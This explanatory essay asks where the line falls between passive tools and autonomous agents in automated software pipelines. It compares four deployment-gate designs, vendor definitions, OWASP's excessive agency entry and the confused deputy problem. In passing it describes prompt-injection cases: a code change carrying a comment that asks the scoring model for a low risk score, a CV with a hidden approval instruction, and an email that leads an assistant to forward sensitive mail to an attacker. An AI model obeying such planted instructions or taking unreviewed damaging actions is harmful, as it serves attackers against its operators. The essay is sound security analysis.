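# Passive tools and autonomous agents in automated software pipelines: where the line lies

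## How an automated pipeline runs, and where a language model enters it

An automated software pipeline is a series of steps that builds, tests, changes or releases software. It starts on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a developer submitting a change, and then runs without anyone typing the commands. For most of their history, pipelines followed only steps that developers had written in advance. Some steps now send text to a language model and act on its response, which can mean labeling a bug report, merging a change into the main copy of the code or releasing a new version to customers.

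Such a component might be a passive tool, like a compiler, or an autonomous agent. Views differ on what separates the two. Some hold that it depends on who chooses the next step, others on whether outputs take effect without review, and others on whether the system pursues a goal. Another view is that there is no sharp line, because autonomy comes in degrees.

The answer matters because it determines which permissions, tests and approvals a component gets. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from four countries, tells organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, give it the fewest permissions the task allows, evaluate it more thoroughly than a plain language model, and include points where a person must approve. The agencies distinguish agentic AI from generative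 AI, which produces text or images for people to use, because agentic systems can act without human intervention. A model that returns a number, which a script then uses to release software, fits neither description well.

NIST, the US standards agency, plans separate sets of security controls for language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents and groups of agents in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. As of October 2026, the project page offers a concept paper and an outline for the predictive set, but no agent set yet. A team whose model scores code changes could argue for the predictive set, since NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* counts automated decisions such as reviewing job applicants' résumés as predictive AI. The team could also argue for the assistant set or, if the score triggers a release, the agent set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*,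 a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), excludes systems without a particular program structure, the agent loop, so its controls are not written with a scoring step in mind.

*Claude Agent Step security and compliance*, part of the manual for Octopus Deploy's deployment software, includes a sample policy that blocks any production run containing an enabled step that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The policy checks only the type of step, so it would block even an agent limited to reading log files.

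### From trigger to log

When a developer submits a corrected price calculation for an online shop, the submission triggers the pipeline. GitHub, whose Actions service runs pipelines for code on its site, also lets a schedule or a person start one. The trigger starts one or more jobs. Each job is a set of steps that run on one machine, by default in order, such as fetching the code, building the program and running the tests. A failed step stops the job by default, according to GitHub's primer, so a change that breaks the tests normally isn't released.

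Next comes a branch, a point where a condition selects which step runs. If the tests passed, start the release job; if they failed, notify the developer. (Programmers also use "branch" for a parallel copy of the code, which is a different thing.)

The release job needs a credential, a secret string that proves to another system that the job is allowed to change it. For each job, GitHub creates a token that works only in the repository containing the pipeline and expires when the job ends, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. A developer can restrict the token further, for example by letting the job read code but write only to the list of reported issues. The key to the shop's production server is a separate secret that the developer has to give the job. A component's authority is the set of changes that these permissions and credentials allow it to make, regardless of its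 instructions.

The job uses the key to replace the running version of the shop. A downstream action is a change of this kind that a model's output sets off, such as a merge, a deployment or a message to a customer. The service also logs each step, and somebody will read the log if the prices come out wrong.

The orchestrator is the software that starts the steps, makes one job wait for another, passes data between them and retries failures. It can also prevent some accidents. On GitHub, for example, most events that a job causes with its own token do not start a new run, so a job that submits code will not keep restarting itself. None of this requires judgement about prices. An orchestrator can start hundreds of runs a day and change a production system at night using only conditions that a developer wrote.

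People use several looser words for parts of a pipeline. A script is a file of commands that runs when something starts it, and a scheduled job is one or more scripts that run at set times. A bot is a program that acts on a platform through its own account, often in reply to events; for example, it might label each new issue. A workflow is a pipeline, or part of one, whose steps and branches a developer wrote in advance. These words overlap a good deal, and any of them can apply with or without a language model. A labelling bot might match keywords or send every issue to a model, and the two can look identical from the outside.

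### Three places for a model

The simplest arrangement is a single model call. A pipeline step assembles a prompt, sends it to the model and receives one output, which may be prose, such as draft release notes, or a score. The model has only the text that the step supplied and cannot open other files or look anything up.

A model can also serve as a router that chooses among branches written in advance. For example, it might label a bug report "billing", "security" or "other", but it cannot add a fourth option, and the orchestrator then starts the matching branch. A router differs little from a plain model call, since a model that returns a score becomes a router once somebody adds a condition such as "if above 5" to the next step.

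The third arrangement is an agent loop, which *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, the program around the model, called the harness, queries the model with the task. Second, it checks the reply for requests to use a tool, such as a search or a shell command. Third, it runs those tools, in some set-ups only after a user has given permission. Fourth, it adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again, until a reply marks the task as finished. More than one vendor uses this design. *Agent Loop*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents framework, describes the same cycle, as does InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) for OpenAI's coding agent.

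Anthropic's developer documentation gives a worked example in which the prompt is to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model outputs a structured request to run the test command. To complete the turn, the harness reads the request, applies its permission rules, runs the command and appends the result (three failures) to the conversation. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of two files. In the third, it requests an edit and then another run of the tests, which pass. The fourth output contains only text, so the loop ends. Nobody set this order in advance, and the second turn would probably have gone differently if the first command had reported a missing package. Throughout, the model only produces text, some of which the harness turns into commands and runs.

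Developers can cap the number of turns. A cap of two would have stopped Anthropic's example before the edit, and the default in Octopus Deploy's *Getting started with the Claude Agent Step* is ten. Harnesses also handle forbidden requests differently. Anthropic's kit returns the rejection to the model as the tool's result, and the next output is typically a different attempt or a message that the model cannot proceed. In Octopus Deploy's, a denied tool call makes the whole step fail.

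A loop's authority depends on its tools and credentials rather than its structure. A loop with file-reading tools and no credentials that permit changes can run for fifty turns and alter nothing, while one with a production key can alter a live system in a single turn. Vendors now offer loops as ready-made pipeline parts, so a team often sets a loop's authority by filling in a few fields on a settings page. Atlassian's *Agentic Pipelines now supports Claude Code*, for example, describes an open beta in which a pipeline can give an agent the name of a flaky test (one that passes and fails erratically) and the place from which to propose a fix.

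All three arrangements are open to prompt injection, in which the model follows untrusted input (text from someone with no right to instruct it) as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant whose CV, which a model is scoring, contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. He argues that this weakness may never go away completely, because language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions.

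### One pipeline in four versions

Suppose a team makes 200 changes a week to its software, about 40 per working day, and wants help deciding which can go live.

In version A, a fixed rule checks the location of every file in a change. If the change touches only documentation, the pipeline deploys it. Any other change waits for a person. The rule is crude, since a one-letter correction to an error message in the code has to wait while a dangerously wrong sentence in the manual is deployed immediately. But the wording inside the files can't affect the decision, because the rule uses only their locations.

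In version B, one model call reads the change and returns a risk score from 1 to 10. The pipeline deploys the change if the score is 3 or below and otherwise waits for a person. The model has no tools or credentials; a line of code compares the score with the threshold, and the release job carries out any deployment. However, the author of a change can include a comment asking the model for a score of 1.

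Version C replaces the call with an agent loop. It can read related code, run tests in an isolated copy and search past incident reports, in whatever order the model's outputs specify. It can write only proposals, and a person must approve each one before the release job, which keeps the credential, deploys anything.

Version D is the same loop with the deployment credential. When an output requests the deploy command, the harness runs it without anyone approving the change first.

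| Version | What examines the change | What settles deployment | Where the deployment credential sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rule about file locations | The rule | Release job |
| B | One model call | The score, at 3 or below; otherwise a person | Release job |
| C | An agent loop | A person | Release job |
| D | An agent loop | The loop | The loop |

A and D clearly belong at opposite ends of the range from passive tool to autonomous agent. B and C are harder to order because they differ in two ways. The control flow (the order in which steps run, and what decides it) is fixed in B and open in C, but of the two, only B can change the production system without human review.

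### A product that resembles version B

Teams can already set up something close to B. In an Octopus Deploy tutorial, a model rates the commits (recorded code changes) behind a release from 1 to 10 in seven categories, including security, business logic and dependencies. A later step extracts the scores. If any category that the project treats as high-risk scores above 5, a person must approve the deployment; otherwise the pipeline continues without approval. In the first of two example runs, three commits that add gibberish to a text file get low scores and go through automatically. In the second, two commits that update dependencies and change how the application handles web addresses trigger the approval step.

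That demonstration used hand-picked commits and ended with a mock deployment. It shows that the parts work together, but it gives no error rate. A team would most want to know how often a harmful change scores 5 or less.

The tutorial also differs from B in that its scoring step is an agent loop, which matters for classification. The prompt contains links to the commits, not their text, so the model has to fetch the content through GitHub tools. The loop's final output is then used in the same way as B's single score. According to Octopus Deploy's *Extending the Claude Agent Step*, the step's agent can by default also read and write files, run commands and reach the web, within whatever permission and sandbox controls the team sets. The tutorial calls for a GitHub token with "repo" scope, which allows writing to repositories as well as reading them. A team that wants the step only to read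 and score has to enforce that through the list of allowed tools.

Octopus Deploy's *How the Claude Agent Step works* labels the step an alpha release and warns against building critical, unattended automation on it. A run in which the agent gives up but exits cleanly counts as a success, so the company advises adding a deterministic check, one that always gives the same result for the same input. When an agent tests a service before promotion, Octopus Deploy recommends treating the agent's verdict as a helpful check and "not a hard gate". The tutorial is hard to reconcile with that advice, because low scores alone are enough to skip the human approval.

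The same company's sample policy would block this project in production because the project contains the agent step. If a team rewrote the scoring as an ordinary script that pastes the commit text into one model call, the policy would allow the project, even if the threshold and automatic release stayed the same.

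## The view that the line lies in who chooses the next step

The Octopus Deploy policy makes sense if the line between tool and agent lies in who chooses the next step. On this view, a component is an agent if a language model's output determines the next step during the run, and a tool if a developer set the possible steps and their order beforehand. The classification doesn't depend on how much the component can change or whether anyone reviews its output.

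### How its holders put it

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang (December 2024), is an influential statement of this view. In what they call a workflow, models and tools run "through predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. They class both as "agentic systems", so treating their distinction as one between passive tools and agents goes further than they do.

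Their purpose is practical. They advise developers to try a single model call first, to use a workflow when a well-defined task needs predictable handling, and to use an agent for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. They warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

Anthropic has since revised the post, whose examples now name models from late 2025. The wording of the distinction is still the same as in the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted from the original in a note also titled *Building effective agents*. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). A later Anthropic guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, still uses the longer contrast.

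The current web edition of OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts an application as an agent only if it uses a language model to control how the work proceeds. This excludes simple chatbots, single-turn models and sentiment classifiers, which contain a model but don't use it this way. An agent uses the model to manage execution, recognise when the work is complete and select tools according to the current state of the task. OpenAI first published the guide in April 2025, when BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* (2025) covered it.

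OpenAI and Anthropic use "workflow" differently, which causes confusion. OpenAI uses it for any sequence of steps toward a user's goal, including one that an agent works out as it goes, while Anthropic uses it for the alternative to an agent. OpenAI also has more than one definition of an agent. Its tutorial *Building agents* defines an agent as a system with instructions, guardrails and tools that takes action on a user's behalf, in contrast to a chatbot that only answers questions. This definition emphasizes whether the system acts outside the conversation, regardless of who chose the steps.

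Microsoft bases a set of questions on this view for developers who use its Agent Framework, a library for building these systems. The main question is whether the model or the developer should decide what happens next. Microsoft asks this about which subtask comes next, whether to involve another agent, when to ask a person, and how to handle partial failure. For example, if the developer decides when to ask a person, the workflow has an approval gate at a fixed point. If the model decides, requests for approval come up as it calls particular tools.

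The answers can differ within a single component. In version C of the example pipeline, the model's outputs determine what to read and test next, but the developer has decided that a person steps in before every deployment. Classifying C as either a passive tool or an autonomous agent therefore requires giving most of the weight to the question about subtasks.

Microsoft also uses the word "agent" inconsistently. Its overview of the same framework lists "a single LLM call (possibly with tools) suffices" among the reasons to use an agent, so the term covers components that Anthropic and OpenAI would not call agents. The overview also advises developers to write an ordinary function if one can do the job.

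Willison (2025) specified a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had collected definitions for years, including 211 from Twitter that he sorted into 13 groups with a model's help. He explains "to achieve a goal" as a stopping condition and accepts that another model may set the goal. His *What is agentic engineering?*, from March 2026, keeps the definition and adds that the agent is the software that calls the model and runs the requested tools, with the model as one part of it.

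*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) draws a similar line for software development agents. It defines such an agent as a program that relies on a language model to plan and execute a sequence of actions, and that interacts with its environment by performing the actions the model suggests. The definition excludes programs in which a hard-coded algorithm issues a fixed sequence of model queries.

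Version D is an agent under all these definitions. Version B's model has no tools, runs once and returns a number to code that somebody else wrote, so Version B is an agent only under Microsoft's looser usage.

### What a team can check before the run

The best argument for the view is that a team can examine written branches before the pipeline runs. After the model call in version B, the pipeline can only deploy the change or wait for a person. A team can test the comparison with all ten permitted scores and a few replies that aren't a whole number from 1 to 10, and so cover everything the pipeline can do with the model's output. These tests show that no score, however the model arrived at it, can make the scoring step start anything except a release or a wait, though they don't show that the scores are right.

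Nobody can do the same for version D. Suppose its loop has five tools, uses one per turn and stops after ten turns. The ten tool calls could then come in 5^10 sequences, about 9.8 million, before counting the arguments each call could carry. If one tool runs shell commands, its argument can be almost any program. The team therefore has to run the loop on a sample of changes and judge from those runs how it will behave on the rest.

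Written branches also make it cheaper to reconsider a rule. Because the model in B contributes only a number, a team can take the roughly 800 scores that the pipeline recorded last month and work out exactly which releases a threshold of 2 would have held back. Version D's logs can't answer the equivalent question about a new instruction. A different command in the second turn would have brought back a different result, and everything after it might have changed. (B loses this advantage if the team rewrites the scoring prompt, since the old scores then say little about the new ones.)

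Some evidence suggests that agent loops are hard to follow after the fact. Hutter and Pradel, who built a debugger for them, report that a typical run involves dozens of iterations and hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They asked twelve participants to find bugs in the programs that run such loops. Those who worked from raw logs succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had the debugger. The group was small, and nobody debugged a fixed workflow for comparison, so the study doesn't show that workflows are easier to debug. But the results suggest that keeping a log isn't enough to make a loop understandable.

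*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers on building these systems. It points out that when a model directs execution, the path can vary from run to run, and a failure can involve both the model's decisions and the tools. It also finds less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation than from controlled evaluations. The case for written branches therefore rests mainly on the structure of the programs, and much less on records of how the two designs have performed in use.

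### Replay

Some orchestrators go further and enforce a separation between written code and model output. These durable orchestrators record each step so that a run can survive a crash. Temporal, a company that makes one, requires workflow code to be deterministic, meaning that it must make the same decisions given the same recorded history. Anything that could turn out differently a second time, such as a network request, a database query or a model call, must go into a separate unit called an Activity. The orchestrator records the Activity's result in an ordered log called the Event History.

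Suppose version B runs on this system. The workflow code passes a change to an Activity that calls the model, and the system records the model's score of 3 in the Event History. The code compares the score with the threshold and requests the deployment. Partway through, the machine running the workflow code crashes.

In Temporal's walkthrough, the service waits for a time limit, ten seconds by default, and then schedules the work again. The machine that picks it up starts the workflow code from the beginning with the original input. When the code reaches the model call, the machine reads the recorded 3 from the history instead of calling the model again, so the code takes the same branch as before and the run continues from where it broke off.

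If the workflow code had called the model directly, the second call might have returned a 4. The code would then have taken the branch that waits for a person, even though the history showed it had already requested a deployment. Temporal's rule exists to prevent this mismatch. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has the same rule for its durable functions. Code that isn't deterministic goes inside a step, and on replay the step returns the value it saved the first time.

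Developers can also fetch the history of an actual run and replay it in the application's tests, as Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* explains. This can catch workflow code that no longer produces the recorded decisions.

Agent loops can run on the same machinery, even though its division between fixed code and the model seems to fit the view exactly. Some developers had concluded that a loop could never meet the determinism rule, and Temporal (2025) answered them with a sample program whose workflow code runs an agent loop, with each model call and each tool call as a separate Activity. After a crash, the code reads back the recorded choices and arrives at the same point. The company describes such agents as "deterministic in execution" but not predetermined, and names OpenAI's Codex web agent as one that runs on its software.

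Version D could therefore be as replayable as version B. Replaying D reproduces the steps the loop took, which is useful for investigating an accident, but nobody could have listed those steps in advance. Because replay doesn't separate tools from agents, the view has to rest on what a developer can list before the run.

Temporal's sample also shows a weakness in the phrase "predefined code paths". The loop, which asks the model, runs a tool, adds the result and repeats, is itself a predefined code path. It differs from B because the code leaves the tool's name and arguments unspecified, and the model's output supplies them. A sharper test is whether the code, before the run, already names every action the run could take.

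### Cases that the definitions sort differently

In routing, a model's label selects one of several branches. Anthropic counts this as a workflow and gives the example of sending customer questions, refund requests and technical problems to different processes. OpenAI's guide presents a nearly identical program as a multi-agent system. In it, a model called a triage agent reads a question about a delivery and hands it to one of three others, for technical support, sales or orders.

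On the sharper test the router is a tool, because a developer wrote the list of destinations, even though the model selects one of them. People who hold this view have to take "choosing the next step" to mean drawing up the options rather than selecting one. Otherwise version B would count as an agent, since its score selects between two branches. The problem with this reading is that an agent loop also selects from a list of tools that a developer wrote. The loop differs in that it selects again after each result and fills in the arguments freely, which makes millions of different runs possible. That looks partly like a difference of degree, which is one reason some people prefer a scale of autonomy to a line.

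An orchestrator model, which divides a job into subtasks and assigns them to other models, is harder to classify. Anthropic counts this arrangement as a workflow, even though Schluntz and Zhang write that the subtasks "aren't pre-defined". Microsoft's questions suggest that it is an agent, because the model decides which subtask comes next. Yet Microsoft's workflow templates include one in which a manager agent coordinates specialists dynamically.

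Anthropic's choice has some basis, because the outer order (divide, assign, combine) is fixed, but whether that is enough depends on what the workers can do. Suppose an orchestrator model splits a change to 30 files into 30 review tasks, and each worker is a single model call that returns comments. The number of calls varies, but the developer knows beforehand that the workers can only return text. If the workers can edit files and run commands, the orchestrator's free-form instructions determine what gets edited and run, and nobody could have listed the possibilities beforehand. The review set-up is a tool by the sharper test, and the editing set-up is an agent. Coding products that make complex changes to several files at once, one of Anthropic's own examples, are probably agents too.

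In a retry loop, one model call writes something, such as release notes, and a second gives feedback on it, repeating until the text passes. Anthropic calls this the evaluator-optimizer pattern and counts it as a workflow. OpenAI and Microsoft both say that the model in an agent decides when to stop, so by their descriptions the loop has at least one feature of an agent.

A loop that only writes and criticises text is fairly clearly not an agent if its rounds are capped. With a limit of five rounds, it can run in only six ways: approval in any one of the five, or no approval at all. A team can test what the pipeline does in each case. Without a cap, the number of possible runs is unlimited, although every run repeats the same steps and the main danger is probably a large bill. Willison's definition also excludes the loop, because it runs no tools.

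Most real systems combine the two designs. Microsoft describes workflows in which a fixed graph controls the process and agents handle the steps that need reasoning, and considers this the usual arrangement in production. Octopus Deploy's risk-scoring tutorial, for example, puts an agent loop in one step of a fixed pipeline. Here the view works only if a team applies it to each component separately, classing the pipeline as a workflow and the scoring step as an agent. Calling the whole system a fixed workflow is correct about the order of the steps, but one of those steps may still be able to run any command its tools permit.

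Labels can also mislead in the other direction. Microsoft's framework lets a developer wrap a workflow so that other software can call it as if it were an agent. A component's name or interface is therefore poor evidence of how it works.

Claude Code's newer "dynamic workflows" feature raises a problem that the 2024 definitions did not cover. The model writes a script that coordinates many subagents, and a separate program then executes the script. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), the model can write a harness suited to the task.

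The branches in such a script exist before it runs, as in any workflow, but no developer wrote them. The script is part of an agent's work if the classification depends on who wrote the branches, but if it depends on when they were written, the script is a workflow as soon as the model finishes writing it. Anthropic's documentation recommends the feature for, among other things, orchestration that a user can "read and rerun". Suppose a developer reads the script on Monday, finds it sound, saves it and runs it again on Friday. On Friday no model decides the order of the script's steps, though each subagent may still choose its own. The case for listing branches beforehand applies to Friday's run just as it would to a script the developer had written. It applies to Monday's first run only if the developer read the script before it started, so inspection before the run seems to matter more than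 authorship.

### A proposal to put a number on it

If the question is who controls the sequence of steps, it might be possible to answer it from logs. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a paper on automated security testing, propose a measure for this purpose. They argue that what separates an agentic system from a scripted one is "where control lives", whether or not the script contains a language model, and they define

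α = I(P;O) / H(P)

P is the plan a run actually executed, meaning its sequence of tool calls with their arguments and targets. O is the sequence of observations the run produced.

H(P) is the entropy of the plan, which measures how uncertain someone would be about the plan before the run. If the possible plans have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H(P) is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them, measured in bits. Two equally likely plans give an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely plans give 3 bits.

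I(P;O), the mutual information between plan and observations, is the uncertainty about the plan, H(P), minus the average uncertainty that remains once the observations are known. So α is the share of that initial uncertainty that the observations remove, and it lies between 0 and 1. When a pipeline always executes the same plan, H(P) is zero and the fraction is undefined, so Noumi and colleagues set α to 0.

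Version A is a good test because it contains no model. Its two plans are to deploy the change or to wait for a person. If 30% of changes touch only documentation, H(P) is about 0.88 bits. The rule observes the list of changed files, which fully determines the plan, so I(P;O) is also about 0.88 bits and α is 1, the highest possible value. α is also 1 for any other percentage, as long as both plans sometimes occur.

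An agent loop with eight equally likely plans has an H(P) of 3 bits. If 1 bit remains unexplained once the observations are known, perhaps because models generate text with some randomness, then the observations account for 2 of the 3 bits and α is 2/3. By this measure, the agent loop is less agentic than a rule about file locations.

With plausible numbers, version B falls between the other two. If half of all changes go live, H(P) is 1 bit. The observation here is the text of the change. If one change in ten is so close to the threshold that scoring it again would be a coin flip, and the rest always get the same result, 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain and α is 0.9. The three versions then rank in the opposite order from the one that anyone who holds the view would want.

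The measure would still fail if a defender counted the list of files as an input and only what turns up during the run as an observation. An ordinary pipeline that runs the tests, then releases the change if they pass and notifies the developer if they fail, makes its observation during the run. The test results determine which of its two plans it executes, so α is again 1.

Noumi and colleagues illustrate the scripted case with a pipeline that always runs the same three scanners in the same order. α measures how closely a system's steps depend on its observations, so it separates this pipeline from a system that responds to what it finds. But a script with a single written condition can also respond to what it finds, and a team can't tell from α who wrote the branches.

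A second difficulty with the definition is that the observations include the tools' results, which often reveal which tool produced them. If they always do, a loop that picked its tools at random would score close to 1, because anyone who saw the observations could reconstruct the plan. Noumi and colleagues suggest estimating α by comparing how much plans vary over repeated runs on one target with how much they vary across different targets. By that method, the same random loop would score about 0, since its plans would vary as much on one target as across many. The formula and the estimate can therefore disagree almost completely.

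The entropy H(P) alone fits the view better. In these examples it is 0.88 bits for version A, 1 bit for version B and 3 bits for the loop, which is at least the right order. It doesn't work in general, because a handwritten script with sixteen equally likely branches has 4 bits and would outrank the loop. Someone still has to read the code to find out who wrote the branches.

### Where the four versions fall

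On this view, A and B are tools and C and D are agents. The written code in A and B lists everything the component can trigger. In C and D, the model's outputs determine which files to read, which tests to run and in what order, and in D they also determine when to deploy.

The obvious objection is that B can do as much harm as D, and that both are vulnerable to prompt injection. If a change that corrupts customer orders gets a score of 3, it goes live without anyone looking at it, just as it would if D's loop had requested the deployment.

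Defenders of the view reply that B's possible actions are known in advance. The worst B can do is release the change somebody submitted. A team can prepare for that one event, for instance by keeping the previous version ready to restore, or by never sending changes to the payment code through the scoring step. D's loop holds the deployment credential, so depending on what the credential permits, the loop might deploy a different version, deploy the same one repeatedly, or change a setting unrelated to the submission. The team would have to think of each possibility to guard against it.

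The reply shows that B's failures are easier to anticipate, but not that they are rare or small. A release can delete customer records even if "release" is one of only two actions on the list. How often the model triggers the wrong action depends on how good the scores are, not on the number of possible actions.

Version C presents the opposite problem. Under this view, it belongs with D because a model's outputs determine its steps, which is a good reason to test it like D, by running it on many cases. But a team that set permissions by this view alone would restrict C more tightly than B, even though C can only propose releases and B can trigger them.

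## The view that the line lies where outputs take effect without review

A team that worries more about what reaches production than about who ordered the steps would instead restrict B more tightly than C. On this view, a component is an agent if its output changes something before anyone has checked it, and a tool if the output has to wait for a check. Even a very simple component can be an agent, and the number of steps that led to the output doesn't matter. Security engineers come to this view by asking how much damage a wrong output can do. Some laws contain a version of it, mostly because somebody has to answer for a decision that no person made.

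### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, including one for applications built on language models. In the latest edition of that list, released in August, "excessive agency" ranks third, up from sixth in 2025 (OWASP, 2026). The previous edition's entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. The definition therefore applies equally whether the model invented a fact or was manipulated by a prompt injection.

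The 2025 text traces the problem to three causes, and the 2026 edition still describes it in those terms, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive functionality means the model can reach functions the job doesn't need, as when a team wants a model to read documents and installs an extension that can also delete them. Excessive permissions means the extension's account on another system has more rights than the task requires, such as the right to change database records when it only needs to read them. Excessive autonomy means a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval, as in OWASP's example of an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

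OWASP uses the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail to show how the causes combine. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The team could have stopped the leak by using an extension that only reads mail, connecting it with a read-only credential, or making the user press "send" on every message.

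Version D can have all three problems. Its loop might include a shell tool it rarely needs, its credential might permit changes to unrelated settings, and nobody approves the deployment. Version B has only the third, because its model has no tools and a careful team can limit the release job's key to releasing the submitted change. Limiting functions and permissions protects against actions outside the job, but B's job is to release changes, and its main risk is releasing one on the basis of a bad score. Even with these limits, B is about as likely as before to release a change that corrupts customer orders.

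OWASP doesn't use the entry to distinguish tools from agents. It reserves "agent" for systems in which a model decides dynamically which extension to call, which is close to the view that the line depends on who chooses the next step. It recommends human approval only for high-impact actions, as does Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, which adapts the entry for phone apps. Drawing the line at unreviewed effects turns one of OWASP's three causes into a definition.

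The 2026 edition has its own boundary, and B falls partly on each side of it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, explains that this list covers a model as a component inside an application, while a separate OWASP list covers a model as an actor, with tools, memory between sessions and consequences it can cause downstream. B's model has the consequences but neither the tools nor the memory. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* turns the boundary into three questions about every AI component: whether it can call tools or other systems, whether it carries state between sessions, and what it can write to and what is downstream. B's model does neither of the first two, but it writes one number and the production system is downstream, so a team that asked only the first two questions would miss the risk.

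Some evidence suggests that plain wrong answers do harm in this way. For the 2026 ranking, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of each entry's position and the incident data for one quarter. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap of any entry. The edition's explanation, as Invicti reports it, is that other software now acts on what a model returns, so a mistake in the text becomes a mistake in another system. This can happen without an attacker or an agent loop. However, the categories describe kinds of weakness rather than program structures, so a team can't use the ranking to determine whether single model calls do as much damage as loops. The data also cover only reported incidents, not how many systems ran without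 trouble.

### The confused deputy

A10 Networks, which sells network security products, draws the line at credentials. It says a standalone model only generates suggestions, while an agent runs with credentials and permissions that an attacker can inherit. B's model has no credential, but an old problem in computer security shows that this isn't enough to make it safe.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company had a compiler that collected statistics on its own use. To store them, the compiler had permission to write to any file in its home directory. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging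 output replaced the billing records. The user could not have overwritten that file directly.

A summary of Miller and colleagues' *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) defines a confused deputy as a program that manages authority from several sources and can be manipulated into misusing it. GNU's *confused deputy* attributes the problem to the separation of designation from authorization. At Tymshare, the user designated the file, and the compiler supplied the permission to write to it. A compiler is the usual example of a passive tool, so a program needs no judgement to be a confused deputy.

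In version B, the author of a change has no right to deploy it. The author adds a comment asking the model for a score of 1, the model returns 1, the comparison succeeds, and the release job uses its key. The author has chosen what goes live, and the pipeline has supplied the authority to deploy it. The model never held the key, but that makes little difference, since the Tymshare user never held permission to write to the billing file either.

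Hardy's remedy was a capability, a file reference that carries permission to use the file. If a user had to hand over a capability instead of a name, the compiler could write the debugging output only where that user was entitled to write. This doesn't transfer well to B. Requiring authors to supply their own permission to deploy would stop the trick with the comment, but it would also block every ordinary change from an author without that permission, and the team built the pipeline to release those changes.

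Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* relates freedom from such attacks to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted data can't influence trusted data. B can't satisfy a strict version of that requirement, because the text of a change has to influence whether the change goes live. The team can check the result or try to make the score harder to manipulate, but it can't remove the change author's influence altogether.

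OWASP advises developers to put authorization in the downstream system and not to rely on a model to decide whether an action is allowed. B's threshold only checks a number that the model supplied, so a fooled model produces a number that passes, even though the threshold looks like downstream authorization. A release job that blocked every change to the payment code, whatever the score, would be an independent check. Security engineers can accept such an automatic check as a partial substitute for a person, whereas the laws that draw a similar line generally depend on whether a person was involved.

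### An "electronic agent" in 1999

American contract law has had a definition of this kind since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has nearly the same definition but specifies that the review must be missing at the time of the action, so a developer's earlier check of the program doesn't count.

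The Act's drafters were thinking of commerce. If a shop's program accepts an order when nobody is at work, the shop might later argue that there was no contract because no person had agreed to anything. The Act blocks that argument by providing that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent does not need to be intelligent for this purpose, so a few lines of code that accept every order below a certain value would qualify.

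The Act's official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and says that this person is generally responsible for the results. It also distinguishes acting "automatically" from acting "autonomously". The drafters expected that artificial intelligence might one day make autonomous action possible. The Act therefore supplies a test for unreviewed action, but its drafters still considered a program that met the test to be a tool.

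B and D both meet it, since each responds to a submitted change and puts it into production with nobody looking at the change first. In C, a person reviews the deployment. (The Act itself governs transactions between parties, so an internal software release would normally fall outside it.)

### SCHUFA and the score that was only preparation

The harder legal question is how to treat a program that produces only a number, which somebody else then uses. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered it in December 2023 in case C-634/21, usually known as SCHUFA.

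SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit information. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

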